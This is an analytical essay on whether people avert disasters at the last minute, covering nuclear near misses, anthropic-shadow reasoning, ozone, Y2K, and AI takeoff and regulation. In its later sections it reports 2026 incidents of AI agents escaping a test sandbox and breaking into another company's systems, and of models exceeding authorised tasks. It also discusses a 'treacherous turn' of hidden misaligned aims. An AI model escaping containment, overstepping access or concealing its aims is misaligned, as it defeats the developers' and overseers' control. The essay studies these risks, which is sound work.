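On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. As *Petrov Day, nuclear risk, and related discussions* (2023) recounts, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, so he waited for confirmation. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov later told the BBC that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. If so, a general aversion to disaster would not have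 stopped a colleague from reporting an attack. But the report would have led to war only if his superiors had believed it and ordered a launch.

Chatham House, a British research institute, concludes that individuals have prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Other incidents ended because of routine checks. In November 1979 a training program made American computers display a large Soviet attack. Within minutes, officers consulted satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. They could check because somebody had planned for false alarms, so the incident is an example of foresight rather than the MNM effect.

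Near misses are also poor evidence that people tend to intervene late, because an incident counts as a near miss only if something stopped it late. If a technician replaces a faulty alarm before it goes off, nobody records a near miss. A list of near misses would therefore consist of last-minute rescues even if people had prevented most dangers much earlier.

### The anthropic shadow

Another possible explanation for the long nuclear peace is that only worlds lucky enough to avoid nuclear war have anyone left to ask about it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this idea mainly for natural disasters. If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here, so we will find no crater from such an asteroid in our recent past, however often they strike planets like ours. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody can observe.

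In their simplest model, P is the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose that P, the probability of the catastrophe, is 0.5 and Q, the probability that observers survive it, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 worlds, the catastrophe strikes 500, and observers survive in 50 of those. Only 50 of the 550 worlds with observers, or 9 percent, have the catastrophe in their past, although it struck half of all worlds. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that observers who relied on their own history would underestimate its probability by a factor of 5.5.

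### Sandberg's argument from near misses

Wiblin interviewed Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, about nuclear war in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg first ignored the anthropic shadow. He treated every yearly probability of war between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated after each year of peace. After n years, this gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2), or 1.4 percent a year after 70 years, and a median just under 1 percent. Sandberg gave a range of 0.1 to 1 percent for the annual risk.

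Seventy years without nuclear war are weak evidence of safety, even if selection plays no part, because at a risk of 1 percent a year the chance of getting through them is about even. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) considers three routes to nuclear war: an international crisis, an accident or false alarm, and a conventional war that escalates. It estimates the probability over 66 years at more than 50 percent, or slightly over 1 percent a year.

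Sandberg then asked whether the shadow was hiding a greater danger. His argument runs as follows:

1. The more warheads there are, the more likely a nuclear war is to leave no observers.
2. If near misses often led to war, most histories that combined a near miss with large arsenals would therefore have no observers.
3. Observers would mostly find themselves in histories that had stayed away from the brink while arsenals were large.
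4. They would then find few near misses at the height of the Cold War.
5. The near misses we know of show roughly the opposite.
6. Near misses therefore probably did not often lead to war, and selection explains little of our survival.

The second and third steps work like the model above, with a near miss in place of the catastrophe. If half of all histories contain a near miss and one in ten of those leaves observers, only 9 percent of the histories with observers contain a near miss. If nine in ten leave observers, the share rises to 47 percent.

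Sandberg thought that correcting for the shadow would probably not even double his estimate of the risk. He also called this "a very weak update" and thought such arguments were very likely to contain mistakes. Martin quotes his remark that the Petrov incident implies we are slightly safer, but omits these cautions.

One objection to the argument is that larger arsenals come with more forces on alert and more warning systems that can fail, so near misses should be more common when there are more warheads. Selection could remove many of these near misses without reversing the trend. To detect selection, Sandberg would need to know how many near misses to expect without it, and nobody knows that number.

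The known incidents may also be unrepresentative, because what is known depends on what governments have declassified and which periods historians have studied. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) note in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that little public information exists on how often American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms.

Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave some survivors who could ask why it happened. If so, the first step of the argument is weak, but Sandberg's conclusion still holds for a simpler reason. Few worlds would lack observers, so observer selection could not explain much of the peace.

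### Does survival bias the estimate at all?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. Suppose the geological record covers eleven periods and contains one huge volcanic eruption, which life had a one in ten chance of surviving. The probability that exactly one eruption occurs and life survives it is about 3.9 percent if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, but only 0.05 percent if it is 1 in 2. The lower rate explains the record far better, just as it would better explain getting one head in eleven coin tosses.

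Survivors will usually find fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out. A Martian who studied the same rocks would have no reason to reach a different estimate, even though a disaster on Earth would not have prevented the Martian from existing. Thomas expects his assumption about how people should reason from their own existence to remain controversial.

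If Thomas is right, the nuclear peace is ordinary evidence. Hellman and Martin hold nearly opposite views of what near misses add to it. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which one side means war. If the coin lands on the other side 66 times but sometimes teeters on its edge, the risk of war is higher than the results alone suggest. Martin finds a long list of near misses without a war reassuring.

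Both effects are real, because the yearly risk is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that each leads to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, or about 0.86 a year if spread over 70 years. If all were equally dangerous, Sandberg's rule applied to 60 harmless incidents gives each an average chance of war of 1/62. The product is 1.4 percent a year, the same as the rule gave without any near misses. Counting near misses therefore adds no information about the overall risk unless one also judges how close each came to war.

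A long list of near misses without a war may not be surprising. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* reports that near misses typically outnumber real accidents by hundreds to one, so several dozen would usually pass without a war. Martin's explanation is therefore possible but not needed to explain the list. The Cuban missile crisis is reasonable evidence that leaders recoil from nuclear war, but the other incidents could have ended well because of Petrov's judgement, routine checks or luck.

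### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments later tightened it, and rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996.

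Governments acted late on CFCs compared with the first warning, but decades before most of the harm would have occurred. News of the ozone hole probably helped, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Governments then kept strengthening the rules for years. The MNM effect does not include this foresight and persistence.

The ozone disaster would very probably have happened if nobody had acted. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 that world had lost two thirds of its ozone. They assumed that nobody would ever react, as in an epidemic model where people never become more cautious, and people would surely have done something before then. But the main CFCs remain in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, so a late reaction would have worked slowly.

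Acting was also unusually easy. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were able to develop substitutes. Calculations based on American government figures suggested that the United States would gain from its own cuts even if no other country made any.

### The year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known of the problem for decades, but companies and governments did most of the repairs in the second half of the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the repairs. Although the work came late, it was planned around a fixed deadline, and no visible harm had frightened people into it. Free riding was also a minor problem, because each company mainly protected its own business.

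Nobody knows how bad the failures from the Y2K bug would have been without the repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States and had few serious problems, which suggests that Americans fixed many things that could have waited. But these countries also used software that American companies had already repaired, and some of them relied less on computers. The danger was real. In England, the bug caused a computer to give more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Without the repairs there would have been many more failures, though probably not the collapse some people predicted.

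### July 1914, the *Titanic* and the financial crisis

A commenter under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* gave July 1914, the *Titanic*, the financial crisis and Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union as counterexamples. The first three seem weaker as counterexamples on closer inspection, because people did react before the end.

After the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, European governments had five weeks to avoid a general war. Some leaders hesitated at the last moment. On 29 July the Russian tsar cancelled a full mobilisation after a telegram from the German emperor, but he restored the order the next day because his ministers and generals feared that Germany would get ahead of them. The fear of preparing too late outweighed the aversion to war. Kennedy had read a history of that summer, Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, and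 told his brother during the Cuban crisis that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about October.

The *Titanic*'s lifeboats had 1,178 places for about 2,200 people. Many passengers at first thought the ship safer than a small boat in the dark, and some of the first boats left less than half full. As the deck tilted, people rushed to the remaining boats, but the partly empty ones had already left. About 700 people survived. Full boats would have saved nearly 500 more, though about 1,000 would still have died.

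In 2005, three years before the financial crisis of 2008, the economist Raghuram Rajan warned that banks were taking dangerous risks. The commenter who raised this case suggests that traders were reckless because they trusted the authorities to prevent a disaster. Schubert allows for this danger in his post, noting that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves as pessimistic ones do.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Two weeks later the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue, and American share prices fell by almost 9 percent in a day. The House approved a revised version four days later. American unemployment peaked at 10 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the Great Depression. People failed to act in time to prevent the crisis itself, but a late and strong reaction probably averted a second Great Depression.

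### Sorting the cases

The table applies Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking to the seven cases. Apart from his own examples, the entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Too fast | Unclear or hard to observe | Not vivid enough | Conflict or free riding | Harder than expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Averted late |
| Petrov, 1983 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Averted within minutes |
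| Ozone layer | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly averted, early |
| Year 2000 bug | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly averted, by planned work |
| July 1914 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Not averted |
| Financial crisis | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Crisis not averted, depression averted |
| *Titanic* | Partly | At first | At first | No | Yes, too few boats | About two thirds died |

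The two cases of successful early work meet the conditions least, as Schubert would expect. But the Petrov incident meets three of them and ended well, while July 1914 clearly meets only one and ended in war. The conditions may not be equally important, or the Petrov incident may have been less dangerous than it seems. It is also easy to find conflict or confusion in a case once we know it ended badly, so the table illustrates Schubert's idea but doesn't test it.

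### What a fair test would need

Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* explains that scientists usually choose a sample at random so that it represents the whole population. Nobody chose these seven cases at random. People remember them because they ended dramatically or suit an argument. Disasters that somebody quietly prevented are especially likely to be missing.

Studying near misses has made some industries much safer. In a chapter on nuclear risk, Bennett gives the examples of airlines and anaesthesia, where accidents and near misses are frequent, easy to identify and rarely deliberate. Possible uses of nuclear weapons are much harder to study because they are rare and could be intentional.

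A representative sample would have to begin with warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could randomly select warnings of major disasters from a fixed set of sources, such as government risk assessments and insurers' reports from 1950 to 2000. People who do not know the outcomes should classify each warning as a prediction or a conditional warning and record how much time people had to act. Other researchers would then record when anyone acted and estimate what would have happened otherwise, for example by comparing places that acted with similar places that did not.

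The sample would also need forecasts of how people would respond, since Martin and Schubert both claim that forecasters underestimate the response. Many old warnings will have no such forecast. The sample would have to be fairly large too. If forecasters expected people to avert half the disasters and people averted 60 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 independent warnings.

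None of those warnings can have been followed by human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them. Thomas's argument does not solve this problem, because it concerns events that have a fixed chance of recurring, and Thomas grants that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe. A sample could still show whether people react more strongly to a danger to a whole country than to a danger to one town. If they do not, we would have little reason to expect an exceptional effort when all of humanity is at risk.

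## Whether a late reaction would protect against dangerous AI

Martin wanted to learn from the pandemic how people would behave if artificial intelligence became dangerous. Whether a late reaction would protect them depends largely on the speed of AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost every field. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades.

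The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but people would have years to notice it.

### Panic in the final months

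*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* describes a hypothetical slow takeoff lasting a couple of years. Some warning sign gets slightly worse every day. AI safety researchers raise the alarm, but most people ignore them. Smaller disasters come first, and people learn as little from them as they did from SARS and MERS. Governments and major news organisations insist there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late to stop it.

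Martin infers that a takeoff with a little warning might go much better than one with none, even if governments have wasted every earlier warning. This holds, under the timing condition, only if the extra warning gives people enough time to react. If they need six months, lengthening the warning from five months to seven could prevent the catastrophe, but lengthening it from one month to four would not help. A reader asks in the comments how slow the takeoff would have to be to allow a timely reaction, but nobody there offers a figure.

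### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that the change in attitudes might never come, or might come too late to be useful. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. It starts from the experiment in which students sat in a room filling with smoke. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when the alarm rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks signs of approaching AGI will always resemble the smoke, because people can argue about what they mean.

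One of his reasons is that even inventors often fail to see how close they are, and people outside the leading project know even less. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one.

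AI researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. But work on the most advanced systems is always hard, so this feeling will not change as AGI approaches. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which 352 researchers gave very different forecasts depending on the wording of the question. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of this within 44 years, while those asked about every occupation gave even odds within 121 years.

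MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes Yudkowsky, who works there, as concluding that people who wait for agreement will at best act too late to help much, and on average will not act until it is essentially over.

The pandemic partly contradicts this. People could still argue about the evidence in March 2020, yet the suspension of the basketball season worked much like an unplanned fire alarm. A similar event could quickly make worry about AI respectable. But Americans acted only after thousands of Italians had fallen ill, and an equally convincing demonstration of a superhuman AI's abilities might leave nobody able to respond.

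### The advantages of a slow takeoff

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drew pessimistic lessons from COVID-19 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020). In a slow takeoff, people could learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. They had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. The lessons of SARS did not carry over to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the epidemic grew in China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment or tests. In March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu.

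Krakovna concludes that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions become more competent. She and Martin agree about what governments did in January and February 2020, but differ over how much hope to take from their actions in March.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was too pessimistic. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for a danger that grew over several years. AI developers can also decide not to release a dangerous system, a choice nobody had with the virus. Shah expected the causes of misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) to appear in weaker systems first. But he also thought AI might not produce a moment of crisis that would make governments act faster.

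After the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna believed that governments had generally reacted to it faster than to the original virus, although some imposed travel bans when it was already spreading at home. This gave her some hope that small AI disasters could teach institutions to respond better, at least to warning signs like those they had already seen.

One drawback of a slow takeoff is that several developers may build dangerous systems at about the same time, which leaves a careful developer little time to act before a reckless one catches up. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a slow takeoff is probably more likely to end well than a fast one, but is not unambiguously safer.

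### How long a ban would last

A later commenter on *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* accepts that people would react strongly to dangerous AI but doubts that this would help. By the time governments imposed a ban, developers might need only 10 to 100 times more computing power to build superintelligent AI. Researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms, which would eventually make the extra computing power unnecessary. The commenter expects the restrictions to work for several years at most.

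A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If governments cap computing power, the cap holds for

time to halve the computing power needed × log₂(gap)

where the gap is how many times more computing power developers would need at the start. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms would close a tenfold gap in 2.2 years and a hundredfold gap in 4.4 years. The range widens to between 17 months and nearly eight years if one uses the ends of their 95 percent interval, 5 and 14 months.

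These figures hold only if algorithms improve as quickly under a cap as before. They might improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, or more quickly, if AI systems did much of the research. Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but they would have to keep tightening the rules after the initial fear had passed. The commenter adds that highly persuasive AI systems may weaken whatever laws governments pass.

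Even a three-year ban could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safe. Similarly, public caution in 2020 saved many lives because vaccines arrived within a year. Nobody knows whether three years would be enough to solve misalignment.

### Barnett's attentive humanity

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, argued in late 2023 that the pessimists were underestimating how other people would respond. Many stories about AI catastrophe assumed what he called "an inattentive humanity". In one, somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets about it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people would react much more strongly, because oil spills are familiar and the AI would be a poorly understood technology that was rapidly growing more powerful.

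Barnett pointed out that governments and the public had already begun to respond to AI while it was still fairly harmless. He expected this to continue because people often think ahead and listen to experts, and because AI would improve noticeably over years rather than all at once. He gave a 60 to 90 percent probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, for example, or have another AI check its answers for lies.

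He worried more that governments would hastily adopt bad rules than that they would adopt none. He cited as a precedent the American copyright law of 1998, which made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful. Some people say it also discouraged encryption research.

Barnett's forecast goes well beyond the MNM effect. If he is right, rules would grow steadily stricter as AI improves. If Martin's description fits AI, governments would instead act in bursts after frightening events and lose interest in between.

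### Before the accidents, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked AI developers in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major developer paused. That October, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

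The order came too early to be an example of the MNM effect. Politicians were responding to the abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to experts' warnings, not to a disaster. The revocation doesn't fit the effect either. AI had become more capable since 2023, so the danger had not receded. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation, and the party won the election.

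Ordinary Americans did not lose interest in the same way. The Pew Research Center found that the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was still 50 percent in 2025.

American states continued to make rules after the federal government stopped. In the summer of 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there were no laws on catastrophic misalignment. That September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to evade control. New York passed a similar law in December, which takes effect in January 2027.

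Neither state waited for a disaster, which supports Barnett. But California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the law he signed does not prescribe the kinds of tests for deception that Barnett had in mind. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a continuing legal fight over whether states or the federal government should regulate AI, so the state laws may be changed or overturned.

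### The companies react in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, investigated and found that about 700 agents took part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

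In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards that August because of the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

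On 20 September another model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Later that month OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not keep to its authorised tasks as reliably as the company wanted. Anthropic delayed a stage of training to improve security and suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

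These pauses resemble the MNM effect more closely than anything that happened in 2023. The companies had known for years that AI might escape control, but they stopped only when their own systems did something alarming, and then only briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off its models' access to the internet. On 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

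OpenAI and Anthropic also had business reasons to slow down. Break-ins can lead to lawsuits and drive away customers, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product. But Anthropic was about to list its shares and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so both had strong reasons to keep releasing better models. They paused anyway, which suggests that at least some of the concern was genuine.

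A pause may be brief because the company has fixed the problem, as when people go out again after an epidemic has ended. Cutting off internet access addressed how the models had caused trouble, but it did not change their tendency to exceed their limits. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models were more capable but harder to control. Some of these people thought the companies might never release those models. Exame reports that neither company has decided to halt all releases.

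Some leaders of these companies have asked for more than temporary pauses. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow its progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers stay below a common limit on capability until they could monitor their models better. The developers have not yet agreed on a limit.

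### Governments and voters

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. But on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported the next day that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

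On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order imposes no duties on companies. The firm thinks the accord could still matter, because voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

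The accord was still active two months later. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as they had in the summer, so the accord looks like a reaction to those incidents. It also suited the companies, which may prefer promises to laws, and a president whose party faced elections five weeks after he signed it.

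iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose announced purpose is to keep America ahead of other countries.

The American public is more worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published on 8 October, reports a poll in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Slightly fewer than half considered competition with China highly important.

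Some of this comes from worries about jobs and electricity bills rather than fear of a catastrophe. About as many people in the same poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers. HR NEWS reports that opposition to the data centres that house AI computers has more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears, and that voters do not yet rank AI among the issues that decide their votes.

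Even this level of concern has affected politics. Two networks of campaign groups funded by the AI industry and its supporters spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, then cut back sharply as the public's hostility became clear. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. After the Democrats won in November, shares in AI companies fell steeply because investors expected tighter rules on data centres. One business executive told NDTV that AI would probably keep advancing through 2028 anyway, since companies were already building the data centres they needed.

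### A warning about encryption

In December 2026 governments responded to another danger from AI before it had done any known damage. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that AI companies had told the American government about discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in use. The government urged organisations to move to newer methods as soon as possible. Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies supported this call in a joint statement the same day.

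American officials said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*, but they acted anyway. They could act early because the American standards institute had already approved new encryption methods in 2024, mainly to protect data against future quantum computers. Like the response to asteroid 2024 YR4, this response took foresight but little sacrifice, since nobody had to stop developing AI. It may also be too early to judge the response, because replacing encryption across the internet will take years.

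### How a reaction to AI would differ

People would probably react differently to dangerous AI than they did to the virus, because the two differ in several ways that affect how strongly and how soon people react.

#### Speed

OpenAI can stop its own training quickly, but governments have been much slower. Biden's order came 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. The White House accord came about 11 weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the companies have another four months to adopt the minimum standards, so the first modest safeguards will arrive more than six months after the break-in. Even at this pace, governments could react in time if a takeoff lasts several years, but if it lasts only weeks, nobody outside the companies is likely to.

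Experts disagree about how much time there will be to react. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people will be slow to trust it with important work. Pachocki thinks AI may help find better training methods as early as 2027, and that models could then improve faster than the techniques for supervising them.

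#### Certainty

Pachocki's proposal also shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. One measure he suggests for a common limit is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He expects new abilities to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, people who had only a rough idea of the limit failed to cooperate, and for AI even the right unit of measurement is unclear. Developers can also make a model more capable after its initial training without changing this error. That would weaken such a limit, much as better algorithms would weaken a ban.

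Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because they rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. In a response to their article, the AI Futures Project argues that people should not wait for certainty. It cites an article from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted two schools of thought about COVID-19. One extrapolated the virus's exponential growth, while the other doubted that the worst would happen, because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. People who waited until the second school was clearly wrong lost valuable time. But COVID-19 is only one case, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, and many other alarms came to nothing.

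#### Visibility

Anybody could follow the death toll in 2020, but the public learns of most dangerous behaviour by AI only if a company reports it. The most capable models are often used only inside the company that built them. In the summer of 2026 the victims were other companies, which made the incidents hard to hide. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents, like California's, could help the public learn of dangers that have not yet spread beyond the laboratory.

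AI could also become harder to observe as it becomes more dangerous. Unlike a virus, it could change its behaviour because people are monitoring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 of a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI might cooperate while it was weak and turn against people only once they could no longer stop it. If this happened, people would see a reassuring record until the catastrophe, and the feedback loop would not work. The agents of 2026 were not so careful, which gives some support to Shah's expectation that problems will show up early, but a list of incidents would not include an AI that successfully hid its aims.

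#### Memory

No generation remembers a disaster caused by AI, and Martin suspects that people will react less strongly to a threat so unlike anything in their past. The polls are some evidence against this, since most Americans already want tighter control of AI, but they haven't had to give up anything comparable to a year of social life to get it.

The incidents of 2026 could provide the missing experience. OpenAI's changes to its training environment are a small example of a lasting lesson. But repeated incidents that kill nobody could also convince people that they are harmless, as SARS and swine flu did for many Europeans, and this is what happens in Martin's scenario. Krakovna's remarks on Omicron suggest that institutions may do better if later dangers resemble earlier ones, but the dangers from a much more capable AI might not.

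#### Self-interest

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who stayed at home protected themselves. A developer that stops its own misbehaving model likewise protects itself from lawsuits and embarrassment, so it has reason to act without an agreement with its rivals. But a company that stops developing more powerful AI bears the whole burden of stopping and removes only part of the risk, since the others carry on. This may be why developers in 2026 quickly contained their own models but could not agree on a common limit.

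A government is in a better position. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so by restricting them it could remove a much larger share of the risk than one country can by cutting its greenhouse gas emissions. Trump objects that China would then overtake America. If Chinese developers were far behind, a limit would still give people more time, but if they were close, the United States might give up its lead and gain little safety. Whether Chinese developers are far enough behind depends partly on how long American developers would have to wait, and Pachocki's proposal sets no date.

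## What the effect implies for existential risk policy

If people usually act at the last moment to avert disaster, an existential catastrophe is less likely. Will MacAskill, whom Martin quotes, had already factored this into his estimate. In January 2020 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, that he now put existential risk this century at about 1 percent. His earlier figure of 20 percent had mostly reflected his trust in the judgement of Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher.

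One of MacAskill's reasons was how much people should be willing to pay, out of self-interest alone, to survive. If each life is worth $10 million, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth this much to the United States:

300 million people × $10 million × 0.01 = $30 trillion

In the interview he said only "many trillions". MacAskill gave the $10 million figure in a later discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. Economists infer such values from people's choices about small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

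MacAskill also argued that people are usually too cautious about new technology. He thought about 90 percent of the remaining risk came from wartime, when countries are most likely to act against their own interests. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replied that the United States could have done more to stop the build-up of nuclear weapons, and that nobody should be 99 percent sure of surviving such a chaotic century. Wiblin found the low estimate plausible only if it excluded AI.

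Nobody could pay $30 trillion, which is $100,000 for every American, including children, and roughly what the United States produces in a year. Participants in the 2025 discussion objected that officials designed the value of a life for much smaller decisions and that governments apply it inconsistently. But even 1 percent of the sum, $300 billion, is far more than governments spend on preventing extinction.

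### The same sum as a criticism of governments

Shulman and Thornley use the same method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* to show that governments spend far too little on prevention. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate a risk of at least 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade, from Ord's estimates for AI (10 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and full-scale nuclear war (5 percent). An average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

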